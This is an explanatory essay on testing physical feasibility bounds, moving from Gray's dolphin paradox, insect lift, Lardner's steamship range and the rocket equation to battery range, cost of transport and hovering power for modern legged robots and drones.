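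Gray assumed that the water resisted the dolphin as much as it would a rigid model of the same shape towed at the same speed. For a six-foot dolphin, this drag was about 190 newtons, and overcoming it took 1,900 watts. The animal had roughly 16 kilograms of swimming muscle, so each kilogram had to supply about 122 watts. Measurements on highly trained oarsmen implied only 16 watts per kilogram of muscle. At that rate, a 200-pound dolphin would have needed 260 pounds of muscle.

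Since dolphins do swim this fast, one of the inputs had to be wrong, and Gray suspected the resistance. He had used the value for turbulent flow, in which eddies form next to the skin. In laminar flow, where water slides past in smooth layers, the resistance would be about a ninth as large and ordinary muscle would be enough. On that assumption, he calculated that a small porpoise would need 9 pounds of muscle, exactly what it had. Gray cautioned that the only safe conclusion was that water flows differently past a swimming body than past a rigid one.

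Other researchers were less careful. Fish recounts in *A Porpoise for Power* (2005) how the idea that dolphins keep the flow over their bodies laminar shaped research on their swimming for 60 years. In 1960 an engineer named Kramer argued that the dolphin's soft skin kept the flow smooth, and reported that a torpedo coated with an artificial version met 59 per cent less resistance. Cold War navies took an interest, but later attempts to verify the result failed.

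The error was mainly in the muscle figure. Fish (2006), in *The myth and reality of Gray's paradox*, points out that the oarsmen had kept up their effort for three to five minutes, while the dolphin's dash past the ship lasted seven seconds. Muscle can produce much more power in a short burst because oxygen supply doesn't limit it. Fish puts the dolphin's burst power at about 110 watts per kilogram, close to the estimated requirement of 122. The dolphin may also have been riding the ship's waves, which would have lowered the power it needed.

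Biologists later measured the thrust of two trained bottlenose dolphins by filming them with a high-speed camera as they swam through a curtain of small bubbles. The bubbles showed the swirls left by the dolphins' tails, and the strength of the swirls gives the thrust. It reached 700 newtons in steady swimming and nearly 1,470 in a start from rest. In that start, the dolphin produced about 26 watts per kilogram of body mass, more than the 21 that Gray's dolphin had needed. The resistance in steady swimming was three to five times the value for turbulent flow along a flat plate, so the flow was not laminar. These dolphins swam at under 4 metres per second, so the 20-knot sprint remains untested. Fish, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Measurement of Dolphin Thrust Generated during a Tail Stand Using DPIV*, checked the method on dolphins holding themselves upright out of the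 water. The measured force roughly matched the weight that the tail had to support.

### Insects that should not fly

The story that science says bumblebees can't fly goes back at least to 1934, when the entomologist Antoine Magnan, quoted by Snopes, wrote that he had applied the laws of air resistance to insects and found that their flight was impossible. Magnan relied on a calculation by his assistant, André Saint-Lagué, and was writing about insects in general.

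The previous section's formula for lift contains a lift coefficient, *C*. The value for an aeroplane's wing, which moves steadily at a small tilt, does not apply to an insect's wing, which sweeps back and forth at a steep tilt and reverses hundreds of times a second. Cheng and Sun (2016), in *Wing-kinematics measurement and aerodynamics in a small insect in hovering flight*, filmed a small fly with wings 1.4 millimetres long and computed the airflow around them. The average coefficient was about 1.85, several times that of a cruising aeroplane, so using the aeroplane's value would underestimate the fly's lift by the same factor.

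Most of the extra lift comes from delayed stall. When a wing tilts steeply, the air separates from its front edge and rolls up into a low-pressure vortex above the wing, which pulls it upwards. On an aeroplane, the vortex soon breaks away and the lift collapses, which pilots call a stall, but on an insect's wing it stays attached during the stroke, and the next stroke builds a new one. The review *A System-Level Review of Bio-Inspired Technologies for Next-Generation UAVs* credits Charles Ellington and colleagues with identifying this vortex as the main source of lift.

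The wing also gains lift by rotating as it reverses and by striking the air that its last stroke set moving. Some insects clap their wings together and fling them apart, which helps circulation build up around each wing. In Cheng and Sun's fly, a partial version of this added about 7 per cent to the lift. However, the drag on the fly's wings is about 1.4 times the lift, while in larger insects it is no greater than the lift. A designer of insect-sized drones who uses the lift coefficient of 1.85 therefore has to account for the higher drag too.

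### What an existence proof settles

An existence proof is an animal or machine that already does the thing in question. Flying insects showed that Magnan's conclusion was false decades before anyone could explain their lift. But an existence proof shows only that a calculation contains a mistake somewhere. Gray knew his calculation was wrong, looked for the mistake in his assumptions about the water, and found a correction that made the figures agree, although most of the mistake was in his figure for muscle power. When an animal does something that a calculation rules out, it is safer to recheck every input than to adjust the most doubtful one until the answer comes out right.

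An existence proof also covers only what somebody has observed. A dolphin's seven-second sprint is no evidence that it can hold 20 knots for an hour, and a climb on clean glass is no evidence that the climber could do the same on brick. The absence of wall-climbing animals as heavy as a person is very weak evidence that a machine of that weight couldn't climb walls, because evolution has produced only some of the possible designs.

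### A checklist for borrowed constants

Before a number measured on animals goes into a bound on a machine, it should pass these checks:

1. Find out whether the number is a maximum or merely what animals happen to have. Pad area per newton of weight is anatomy, while the force at which a pad comes off is a limit.
2. Match the duration. The oarsmen's power and the dolphin's burst power differ about sevenfold.
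3. Match the way the part works, such as a flapping wing or a steady one, and a pad that peels or one that shares its load.
4. Compare the size of the machine with the sizes measured, and see whether the number stays constant within that range.
5. Ask whether the machine has the part at all. A limit on skin area does not apply to a pad on a frame.
6. Look for an animal or machine that already beats the resulting bound.

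Suppose a company says that its 20-kilogram robot can climb office windows on adhesive feet. The robot weighs 196 newtons, so six Stanford tiles could hold it at 35 newtons each. It needs 12 tiles if half of its feet are off the glass at each step, and 24 with a safety factor of two. Those 24 tiles cover 140 square centimetres, whereas the animals' line would call for 2,000. The robot would need somewhat more tiles if its weight sat far out from the glass, because its upper feet would also have to stop it from tipping backwards. The pads therefore don't rule out the claim, provided that the windows are clean.

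## Checking the energy account: steamships and rockets

A machine that carries its own fuel uses some of its energy to move that fuel. Dividing the energy on board by the energy needed per kilometre gives a bound on its range. This calculation is easy to get wrong because it depends on deciding what counts as on board and what has to make the whole journey.

### What Lardner said about the Atlantic

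According to a popular story, the science writer Dionysius Lardner proved in the 1830s that no steamship could cross the Atlantic, and one soon did. In 1853, Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* denied that Lardner had ever published such a proof or made such a claim.

The denial is slightly overstated. Farr (1963), in *The Steamship Great Western*, reports that Lardner told an audience in Liverpool in December 1835 that a direct voyage from New York to Liverpool was "perfectly chimerical", and people might as well talk of a voyage to the Moon. But Lardner wanted steamers to cross the Atlantic in stages. Lardner (1835), in *Steam Navigation*, proposed a 1,900-mile run from the west of Ireland to Newfoundland and another from there to New York, or a route that stopped for coal at the Azores. An *Edinburgh Review* article that set out his case in April 1837 granted that a steamer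 might sometimes cross in one run, but denied that one could do so regularly against the westerly winds.

So Lardner's bound applied to a regular service without a coaling stop. He derived it in four steps:

1. On 51 voyages between Falmouth and Corfu, the Admiralty's steamers had averaged 7¼ miles an hour.
2. A marine engine burnt about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, so each horsepower needed a sixteenth of a ton of coal per 100 miles.
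3. A ship built for long voyages might carry 1½ tons of coal per horsepower, enough for 2,400 miles.
4. Keeping a quarter of a ton per horsepower in reserve cut this to about 2,000 miles.

The arithmetic is right. At a meeting in Bristol in August 1836, Dionysius Lardner put the limit for a steamship's voyage at 2,080 miles. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who was already building the *Great Western* to steam from Bristol to New York, disputed the calculation at the meeting.

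### Brunel's reply and the coal that was left

Lardner's four steps do not include the ship's size. The *Edinburgh Review* article explicitly assumed that a ship with more capacity needs more engine power in nearly the same ratio, and so burns coal faster in nearly the same ratio too. Brunel had written in January 1836 that a ship's tonnage grows as the cube of its dimensions and its resistance only about as the square. By his rule, a ship of twice the tonnage meets about 1.6 times the resistance. If coal takes up the same share of the ship and the speed stays the same, range grows in proportion to length.

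The *Great Western* left Bristol on 8 April 1838. Farr, who read the engineer's original log, says that she took 600 tons of coal and left about 80 behind in the rush to sail. IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* (2018) gives her average speed as 16 kilometres an hour over 15½ days, which makes the distance about 3,700 miles. She arrived with nearly 200 tons of coal left. GG Archives' *The Great Western* gives the same remainder but a starting load of 800 tons. Farr gives 800 tons as the capacity of her bunkers, so she may not have loaded that much. The table shows the calculation for both loads, using her engines' nominal rating of 450 horsepower.

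| | Lardner's estimate | *Great Western*, 600 tons loaded | *Great Western*, 800 tons loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal carried per horsepower | 1.5 tons | 1.3 tons | 1.8 tons |
| Coal burnt per horsepower per hour | 10 lb | 5.4 lb | 8.0 lb |
| Average speed (miles per hour) | 7¼ | 10 | 10 |
| Range on all the coal | 2,400 miles | 5,600 miles | 4,900 miles |

On either version, the *Great Western* could have steamed about twice as far as Lardner thought possible, but Brunel's rule explains only part of the difference. Lardner's speeds came from ships of 350 to 700 tons, and the *Great Western* measured about 1,340. She was 1.4 times as long as a 500-ton ship of the same shape, which by Brunel's rule would stretch a 2,000-mile limit to 2,800 miles, still well short of New York.

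The rest came from out-of-date constants. Brunel had objected in Bristol that the Corfu packets were old ships, and that a new one could easily make nine or ten miles an hour. The coal figure was doubtful too. Joshua Field, a partner in the engine builders Maudslay, Sons and Field, had told a parliamentary committee that marine engines burnt only 8 pounds per horsepower per hour, but Lardner set his evidence aside as too low. Field's firm then built the *Great Western*'s engines. Lardner also knew that coal consumption was likely to fall. Salt built up in boilers fed with sea water, so crews regularly drained off hot brine, which wasted fuel. Lardner's chapter describes a new condenser that let a ship reuse fresh water, and its inventor claimed it saved up to a third of the fuel.

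The *Sirius*, a coastal steamer with slightly more than half the *Great Western*'s tonnage, provides a rough check on the effect of size. It left Cork with 460 tonnes of coal four days before the *Great Western* sailed, and reached New York just ahead of it. According to IEEE Spectrum, the *Sirius* had to burn several drums of resin, but not its furniture, as later stories claimed. The *Great Western* burnt at most a third more coal over a somewhat longer distance. This supports Brunel's view of the effect of size, though the two ships met different weather.

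### Bickerton's gram of explosive

In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton made a similar calculation about rockets to the Moon, which Arthur C. Clarke quotes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A body must leave the Earth at about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape, and at that speed each gram has kinetic energy equivalent to about 15,000 calories. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive Bickerton considered, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. It therefore holds less than a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, even with nothing else to carry, and Bickerton concluded that the idea was basically impossible. A New Zealand newspaper column of 1935, *Random Notes*, repeated the argument with dynamite and added that people would need an explosive some 50 times more powerful before they could try to reach the Moon.

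Both of Bickerton's figures are about right, and they prove that a lump of nitroglycerine can't throw all of itself off the Earth. But a rocket's explosive doesn't have to leave the Earth. Many grams can burn on the way up and give part of their energy to one gram that goes on. Energy per gram alone isn't enough to work out how many grams that takes, because the burnt gas carries off some of the energy.

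### The rocket equation

Conservation of momentum gives the answer. Suppose a rocket of mass *m* throws a small mass Δ*m* of gas backwards at a speed *c* relative to itself. The rocket's gain in momentum equals the gas's loss, so

*m* Δ*v* = *c* Δ*m*

Burning 1 per cent of its current mass adds 1 per cent of *c* to the rocket's speed. The next 1 per cent is a smaller amount of propellant, because the rocket is now lighter, but it adds just as much speed. Adding up all the small steps from a launch mass *M* to a final mass *m* gives

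*v* = *c* ln(*M*/*m*), or *M*/*m* = e^(*v*/*c*)

This is the rocket equation without gravity or air resistance. By 1916 the American physicist Robert Goddard had nearly reached an exhaust speed of 2.44 kilometres a second in experiments. At 2.44 kilometres a second, escape requires *v*/*c* = 11.2/2.44 = 4.59, and e^4.59 is about 99. A 99-kilogram rocket could therefore bring one kilogram to escape speed by burning the other 98.

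None of those 98 kilograms escapes. Even the last of the gas, thrown backwards from a rocket moving at 11.2 kilometres a second, is still travelling away from Earth at 8.8, which is below escape speed, so it falls back. The energy account also balances. By Goddard's figures, his powder held roughly 1,100 calories per gram, less than Bickerton's nitroglycerine. The payload ends up with about a seventh of the powder's energy, and the gas and the surroundings get the rest.

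If a perfect nozzle turned all of nitroglycerine's 1,500 calories per gram into exhaust speed, the gas would leave at 3.5 kilometres a second and the mass ratio would fall to 24. So by Bickerton's own numbers, a rocket could in principle escape the Earth.

### Goddard's nozzles

Because the exhaust speed is in the exponent, small improvements in it save a great deal of mass. Goddard (1919), in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*, measured how much it could be raised. He calculated exhaust speeds from the recoil of rockets as they fired, and defined efficiency as the share of the powder's heat that became kinetic energy in the gas. An ordinary rocket had an efficiency of 2 per cent and an exhaust speed of about 1,000 feet a second. He then fired dense smokeless powder in strong steel chambers with smooth tapered nozzles, like those of a steam turbine, which let the gas expand and speed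 up as it left. The best efficiency was over 64 per cent and the best speed just under 8,000 feet a second.

With the ordinary rocket's exhaust, the mass ratio for escape would be 99⁸, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Anyone who applied the rocket equation to the rockets of 1915 would have concluded that the Moon was out of reach.

Critics also doubted that a rocket could work in a vacuum, where it had nothing to push against. Goddard had already fired his chambers in one and found much the same speeds as in air. In *That Moon Rocket Proposition*, Goddard (1921) replied that the reaction was greater at a fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than in ordinary air. Another critic expected the rocket to burn up in the atmosphere. Goddard answered that his calculation kept its speed below 2,000 feet a second through the dense air of the first twenty miles, because that also kept the starting mass down.

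Goddard's steel chambers were far too heavy to fly if each held only one charge. He proposed feeding many charges through one small chamber, so that most of the rocket could be propellant, and dropping the empty casings on the way up. Suppose the casings weigh a tenth as much as the propellant they hold. If a rocket keeps them all, its launch mass can't be more than 11 times its final mass, so with an exhaust speed of 2.44 kilometres a second it can't pass 5.9 kilometres a second, even with no payload. If it drops each piece of casing as it empties, Goddard's equation gives a launch mass of about 156 kilograms for each kilogram that escapes Earth's gravity. He proposed to approximate this with a small rocket that fires when the large one below it has finished, now called staging.

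### Campbell's million tons

A forecaster can use the right equation and still get a wildly wrong answer. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell estimated in the *Philosophical Magazine* that a rocket would have to weigh about a million tons at take-off to bring one pound back from a flight to the Moon. Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and brought back a capsule of about 4.9 tonnes, or roughly 600 pounds at launch for each pound returned. Campbell's estimate was too high by a factor of more than three million.

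Clarke found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics and traced his error to two inputs, a flight path that wasted energy and an acceleration so low that the rocket burnt most of its fuel near the ground just holding itself up.

Goddard's paper shows how much a slow climb costs. In constant gravity *g* and without air, a rocket climbing straight up with acceleration *a* needs an exponent (1 + *g*/*a*) times as large as it would without gravity. Take a climb that would need a mass ratio of 10 in the absence of gravity:

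| Upward acceleration | Exponent multiplied by | Mass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3*g* | 1.33 | 22 |
| *g* | 2 | 100 |
| *g*/2 | 3 | 1,000 |

The natural logarithm of Campbell's ratio is about 21, and that of Apollo's is 6.4. Inputs that were, taken together, too pessimistic by a factor of a little over three were enough to produce the whole error. LeConte's limit on the weight of flying machines varied as the sixth power of the engine's specific power, and launch mass is even more sensitive to its inputs because it depends on them exponentially. A calculation of launch mass therefore needs a range for each input, and a flight should be judged impossible only if it fails with the most favourable values that a designer could plausibly reach.

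### Drawing up the account

An estimate that divides energy by distance should first account for what carries the energy, what has to move with it, and what the machine can leave behind or pick up on the way.

| Machine | Carries the energy | Has to move with it | Leaves behind | Picks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamship | Coal | Engines, boilers, hull | Smoke and ash | Air, sea water, coal at ports |
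| Petrol car | Petrol | Engine, tank, body | Exhaust | Oxygen |
| Moon rocket | Fuel and its oxygen | Engines, tanks | Exhaust, empty stages, part of the lander | Nothing on the climb, but air brakes the return |
| Battery robot | Battery cells | Motors, frame, casing | Usually nothing | Charge or a fresh battery at a depot |

The last column can change a figure for specific energy severalfold. Petrol's 45 million joules per kilogram excludes the oxygen needed to burn it, about 3.4 kilograms per kilogram of fuel. A car takes that oxygen from the air, but a rocket has to carry it, which lowers the figure to about 10 million joules per kilogram of petrol and oxygen combined. Lardner's coaling stop at the Azores belongs in the same column. If a robot can swap batteries, their capacity limits how far it can travel between depots but sets no fixed limit on its total journey.

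A battery robot without a depot gains little from the last two columns. A flat battery weighs the same as a full one, so the robot gets no lighter as it goes, which makes its range easier to bound than a rocket's.

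## Bounds that hold: battery range, hovering and running on water

Because a battery robot's weight stays constant, its range takes only a single division, and the one quantity still missing is the energy it uses per metre. Engineers usually express this as a cost of transport, the energy a machine uses per unit of weight and distance:

*c* = *P*/(*mgv*)

where *P* is the power it draws, *m* its mass and *v* its speed. The units cancel, so the same scale fits a mouse and a lorry. A robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 uses as much energy to travel one metre as a perfect hoist would use to lift it half a metre.

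### The range formula

Suppose the battery makes up a fraction *f* of the robot's mass and its cells store *e* joules per kilogram. The robot carries *efm* joules and uses *cmg* joules per metre, so its range is

*R* = *ef*/(*gc*)

Mass cancels out of the range formula, as it does in Borelli's law for jumping. If the cells store 250 watt-hours (0.9 million joules) per kilogram, the battery makes up 15 per cent of the robot's mass and the cost of transport is 0.5, the range is 135,000/(9.8 × 0.5) metres, or about 27.5 kilometres. A 5-kilogram robot dog and a 500-kilogram machine with the same three figures go equally far. These cells hold enough energy to lift themselves about 92 kilometres, so the range is 92 kilometres times *f*, the battery's share of the mass, divided by *c*, the cost of transport.

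Errors in the inputs matter far less here than they did for LeConte's weight limit or Campbell's launch mass. If the cost of transport in the range formula is 20 per cent too high, the calculated range is only 17 per cent too low.

### Cost of transport from cockroaches to tanks

The cost of transport is the input that varies most between machines. Kott, Gart and Pusey (2021), in *From cockroaches to tanks*, collected the mass, speed and mechanical power of more than 300 animals and vehicles, from a cockroach of about a gram to a loaded freight train. Below 35,000 kilograms, one line fits nearly all of them:

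*P* ≈ 1.01 × *m* × *v*

with power in watts, mass in kilograms and speed in metres per second. Dividing by *g* gives a cost of transport of about 0.1. Above 35,000 kilograms, power grows only as about the square root of mass, so the heaviest vehicles move each kilogram more cheaply.

The line fits well across twelve powers of ten, but only loosely for any one machine. Fifteen data points missed it by the factor of about five needed to count as outliers, most of them bicycles and elephants, which both use unusually little energy to move. Biologists can't easily measure the power that muscles produce, so Kott and colleagues used the changing energy of the body's centre of mass instead, which may be half the muscles' output or nearly four times as much. For vehicles they used the engine's rated power, which corresponds roughly to top speed with a full load. The ratio of energy used to weight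 times distance is typically 0.1, but efficient wheeled vehicles on good roads go well below that. An electric car that weighs 1,800 kilograms and uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre has a ratio of only 0.03.

Legged robots did much worse. NASA's humanoid Valkyrie used 52 times the power on the line, and Boston Dynamics' Atlas used 60 times. Two of the most efficient walking robots, the Cornell Ranger and the MIT Cheetah, used 3.0 and 3.6 times the power on the line, while three wheeled or tracked robots were close to the line or below it. Kott and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the robots' lack of tendons. Springy tendons supply up to 45 per cent of the power needed to move in kangaroos and 40 per cent in horses and camels. Springs in a robot's legs can also recycle energy, but they restrict how the legs move and need tuning to the ground.

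Schroeder and Bertram (2018), in *Minimally Actuated Walking*, note that Honda's Asimo had motors at least three to five times as efficient as mammalian muscle, yet its cost of transport was well over ten times a human's, so inefficient motors don't explain the difference. They attribute much of the energy used in walking to the moment when the body passes from one leg to the next. The body is then falling forwards over the back leg, and the front leg has to turn its path upwards again.

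In a simple model of walking, the energy lost at each step depends on when the back leg pushes off. If each leg makes an angle α with the vertical at the changeover, the body's velocity has to turn through 2α. If the front foot lands before the back foot pushes, the front leg absorbs all of the motion along its length, and the walker loses ½*mv*² sin²2α. If the back leg pushes off just before the landing, the loss is ½*mv*² tan²α. For legs of 0.9 metres, steps of 0.7 metres and a speed of 1.3 metres per second, the cost of transport is 0.06 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Shorter steps would reduce it further, although swinging the legs more often also takes energy.

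The model leaves out nearly everything else a robot spends energy on, but it shows that walking has no physical lower limit near 0.5. Good robots of the last few years achieve that figure, and better ones can go below it.

### Robots on one charge

RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, finished a marathon in the Korean city of Sangju on one charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. According to 孙 (2026), in *科学家研发出单次充电跑完马拉松全程四足机器人*, it used 1,280 of its battery's 2,016 watt-hours over a course with 286 metres of elevation change. Its total cost of transport was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a human. Other four-legged robots rarely get past 20 kilometres. The gains came from lighter legs, better motor-driving circuits, and a running gait that the team improved with machine learning.

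Those figures imply a mass of about 45 kilograms. With cells of 250 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery would make up about 18 per cent of that mass, and the formula gives a range of 66 kilometres. The team estimated that RAIBO2 could have run perhaps another 25 kilometres, for a total of 67.

Humanoids have demonstrated less. The American company Figure lists its 2025 model, the Figure 03, at about 61 kilograms, with a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, a running time of five hours and a speed of 1.2 metres per second. The table assumes that it could walk at that speed until the battery was flat.

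| Machine | Battery energy per kg of robot | Cost of transport | Range on one charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 37.5 Wh | 0.5 | 27.5 km |
| Figure 03 | 38 Wh | 0.64 | 22 km |
| RAIBO2 | 45 Wh | 0.25 | 66 km |

Many humanoids carry less energy per kilogram than the worked example. Unitree's H1 has an 864-watt-hour battery in a 47-kilogram body, which is about half as much. Humanoids also use energy while standing still, because their motors hold up the arms and torso and their computers run all the time. In July 2026, 第一财经's *人形机器人现“电量焦虑” 行业正在积极探索换电等不同路线* (2026) gave two to four hours as the usual running time of mass-produced humanoids, which is less than one factory shift. *Advances in Mechatronics and Biomechanics Towards Efficient Robot Actuation* (Malzahn, Kashiri and colleagues, 2019) had already described a few hours as the limit for robots without a cable, while animals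 could keep going for days.

### The robot half-marathons

Beijing has held two 21.1-kilometre half-marathons for humanoid robots. By the formula, a robot with a cost of transport of 0.5 needs battery cells making up 11.5 per cent of its mass to finish one on a single charge, so the distance is feasible, but with little margin.

In April 2025, Tiangong Ultra, a 55-kilogram robot about 1.8 metres tall, won a half marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (Beijing Municipal Government, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing*, 2025). Its crew changed the battery three times, so it covered about 5 kilometres per battery. If each battery was a tenth of the robot's mass and nearly empty when replaced, the robot's cost of transport was about 1.7.

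The organisers then raised the penalties for changing batteries on the course to force teams to improve endurance, according to *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon* (Yang, 2025). In April 2026, the robot Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of 7 metres per second and nearly seven minutes faster than the human world record. Battery swaps remained part of the race, and a judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded them, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Lightning has two batteries that the crew can change without switching the robot off, according to an AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026).

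The winning time fell by more than two-thirds in a year, but speed enters the range formula only through the cost of transport. At 7 metres per second, air resistance on a human-sized body adds only about 0.03 to the cost of transport.

Heat was a bigger obstacle for the fast robots. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that motors could already manage short distances but that cooling limited them over long ones. Lightning pumps liquid through its joints, at more than four litres a minute according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record*. Ding also pointed to the robot's light shins and feet, which lose less energy each time they hit the ground.

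*Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one supplier's statement that the cooling systems had to remove more than 2,000 watts. If a 50-kilogram robot drew 2,000 watts throughout Lightning's race, it would use 1.7 kilowatt-hours, or 6.7 kilograms of cells, at a cost of transport of about 0.6. This is only a rough check, because the 2,000 watts is a cooling capacity, not measured consumption. But it agrees with the formula that, even at record pace, a single-charge race would take a battery of about 13 per cent of the robot's mass.

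Only 47 of the 102 teams finished. Many robots fell or broke, so a large enough battery does not guarantee that a robot will finish. Sprints test the battery even less. By August 2026, Tiangong Ultra had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026).

### Ways round the battery

Fast charging can give a robot nearly as many working hours as swapping batteries at a depot. IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics chose a battery for its next humanoid, Digit 5, that takes 9 minutes to charge for 90 minutes of work. The earlier Digit 4 got two minutes of work for each minute of charging. Over a 24-hour day, the faster charging raises working time from 16 hours to nearly 22, but it doesn't change how far the robot can walk from its charger. The charger also has to supply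 energy ten times as fast as the robot uses it. Agility has not published the battery's capacity, and the first customers will not try the robot until 2027.

A power cable removes the limit entirely for a robot that stays within its length. Fuel raises the limit. A small engine with a generator might turn a quarter of petrol's energy into electricity, which is still about twelve times what a cell of the same weight holds. A robot that burns fuel also gets lighter, so its range follows the same logarithm as the rocket equation:

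*R* = (η*e*/(*gc*)) ln(1/(1 − *f*))

where η is the efficiency of the engine. For a tank that holds 15 per cent of the starting mass, the logarithm is 0.163 instead of 0.15, a gain of only 8 per cent. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the energy in the fuel, which at a cost of transport of 0.5 takes the range to about 370 kilometres, before allowing for the weight of the engine. Boston Dynamics built a petrol-driven pack robot, the LS3, for the US Marines, who decided that it was too noisy to take on patrol.

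Range increases in direct proportion to the energy the cells store per kilogram. Manufacturers have demonstrated cells of about 500 watt-hours per kilogram, which would double the range. 第一财经 describes battery swapping as the most practical short-term answer, semi-solid cells as the most workable transitional one, and solid-state cells as still some way from mass production.

The formula also gives a more generous limit if we assume that today's battery cells make up half of a walking robot's mass. To cover 1,000 kilometres on one charge, the robot would then need a cost of transport of 0.046, less than a fifth of RAIBO2's. A claim of 1,000 kilometres is therefore not credible unless the robot recharges or changes batteries along the way, carries fuel or uses wheels. A claim of 80 kilometres could be true, depending on the battery.

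### The power needed to hover

A hovering drone uses energy without covering any distance, so it needs a different calculation. It stays up by pushing air downwards. Momentum theory, which nineteenth-century engineers developed while studying ships' propellers, gives the least power this takes.

Suppose the machine draws air through an area *A* at speed *v*, and the air ends up moving down at speed *w*. The mass of air that passes each second is ρ*Av*, where ρ is the density of air, and the lift is that mass times the speed it gains, ρ*Avw*. The air gains kinetic energy at a rate of ½ρ*Avw*². The machine also does work on the air at a rate equal to the lift times *v*, the speed of the air where the force acts. These two rates must be equal, so *w* = 2*v*. In a hover, lift equals weight, which gives

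*mg* = 2ρ*Av*²  and  *P* = *mgv* = (*mg*)^(3/2)/√(2ρ*A*)

For a 1-kilogram drone with 0.2 square metres of rotor, *v* is 4.5 metres per second and the ideal power is 44 watts. The derivation does not depend on blades, so it also covers flapping wings and jets. But it assumes that the stream of air narrows freely to half its area below the machine, and a duct that prevents this can cut the ideal power by up to 29 per cent.

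Real drones need more power than the formula gives, because their blades meet air resistance and their motors waste energy. DJI's Mavic 3 camera drone weighs 895 grams, carries a 77 watt-hour battery and hovers for up to 40 minutes, according to the company. It therefore draws about 115 watts, roughly three times the formula's 39 watts for its rotors.

A bigger battery helps a hovering drone less than it helps a walking robot, because the power needed to hover grows faster than the weight. Doubling the mass on the same rotors multiplies the power by 2.8. Hovering time is longest when the battery weighs twice as much as everything else together, and any further battery shortens the flight. With 0.3 kilograms of cells, the 1-kilogram drone could hover for 1.7 hours at ideal power. With 1.4 kilograms of cells, the best amount for the remaining 0.7 kilograms, it could hover for 2.6 hours, which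 is about 50% longer with nearly five times the battery.

The parcel claim from the opening section was that a two-kilogram drone could carry one kilogram for fifty kilometres. With a rotor area of 0.3 square metres, the loaded drone needs at least 186 watts to hover. Flying forwards reduces the power spent on lift but adds air resistance, so hovering power is a fair first estimate. At 15 metres per second the trip takes 56 minutes and uses 172 watt-hours at ideal power, which requires 0.7 kilograms of cells. If the drone needs three times the ideal power, as the Mavic does, the cells would weigh 2.1 kilograms, more than the whole drone. An ordinary multirotor therefore can't make the trip, though momentum theory alone doesn't rule it out.

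A wing makes this easy because it pushes down a much larger mass of air each second, and so can push the air more gently. A small aeroplane whose air resistance is a tenth of its weight, and which turns half of its battery's energy into thrust, has a cost of transport of 0.2. It would need about 82 watt-hours, or a third of a kilogram of cells.

A hovering machine can do the same by enlarging its rotors. In 2013 the Canadian team AeroVelo kept a pedal-powered helicopter in the air for 64 seconds. It had four rotors, each about 20 metres across, and weighed about 130 kilograms with its pilot. The formula gives about 800 watts for that machine, which a fit cyclist can produce for a minute, and hovering close to the ground takes less. With one square metre of rotor, it would have needed 29,000 watts.

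Drones can also save energy by landing instead of hovering. A 1-kilogram drone with a 75-watt-hour battery can perch on a roof and watch a street with a 5-watt camera for 15 hours.

### Why insect-sized robots fall so far short

Momentum theory predicts that smaller fliers need less power per kilogram to hover. The ideal power per kilogram is *gv*, and *v* grows as the square root of the weight carried per unit of rotor area. Under geometric similarity, power per kilogram therefore grows as the square root of length, as it did for Newcomb's aeroplanes. A 1-gram copy of the 1-kilogram drone would be a tenth as long and would need 14 watts per kilogram instead of 44. If the same cells made up the same fraction of its mass, it should hover three times as long.

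Robots of that size use far more power than the formula gives. Harvard's RoboBee X-Wing, which flew in 2019, weighed 259 milligrams and had a wingspan of about 3.5 centimetres. The formula gives about 2.6 milliwatts for it, but it used 110 to 120 milliwatts. It drew that power from solar cells under lamps about three times as bright as the sun and stayed up for less than a second. In January 2025, engineers at MIT presented a 750-milligram flapping robot that hovered for about 1,000 seconds, far longer than earlier robots of its size, but it took its power through a wire. A 21-milligram flier from the University of California, Berkeley, described two months later, flew without a battery or wire, but only inside an alternating magnetic field, which came from an outside coil and spun the robot.

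Shrinking a flier causes several problems. Air is effectively thicker for a small wing, so more of the power goes into drag, as in Cheng and Sun's little fly, and momentum theory leaves that power out. Electromagnetic motors also get worse as they shrink, so many builders of insect-sized robots instead use materials that bend under a voltage. Those materials need hundreds or thousands of volts, and the circuits that raise a battery's few volts to that level add weight. Battery casings can't get much thinner, so in a tiny cell the casing takes up a large share of the mass.

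None of this is a bound on insect-sized robots. If the RoboBee X-Wing needed only its ideal power and could carry 30 per cent of its mass as good cells, it would hover for more than seven hours. That is not a realistic expectation, but bees fly for long stretches on a stomach full of sugar, which shows that long flights are possible at this size. A forecast that small flying robots will continue to depend on wires or bright lamps therefore rests on the state of today's components. The 4.2-gram CoulombFly, built in China and published in 2024, already flew for an hour in natural sunlight. Its 20-centimetre rotor was very large for the robot's weight, so the robot needed little power and could collect enough from the sun.

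### Running on water

Water striders are insects that stand on water by surface tension, which pulls along the edge of whatever touches the surface. The pull grows with the length of that edge, while weight grows with volume, so surface tension fails to support larger animals. A 70-kilogram person would need about 9.5 kilometres of edge to stand on water this way.

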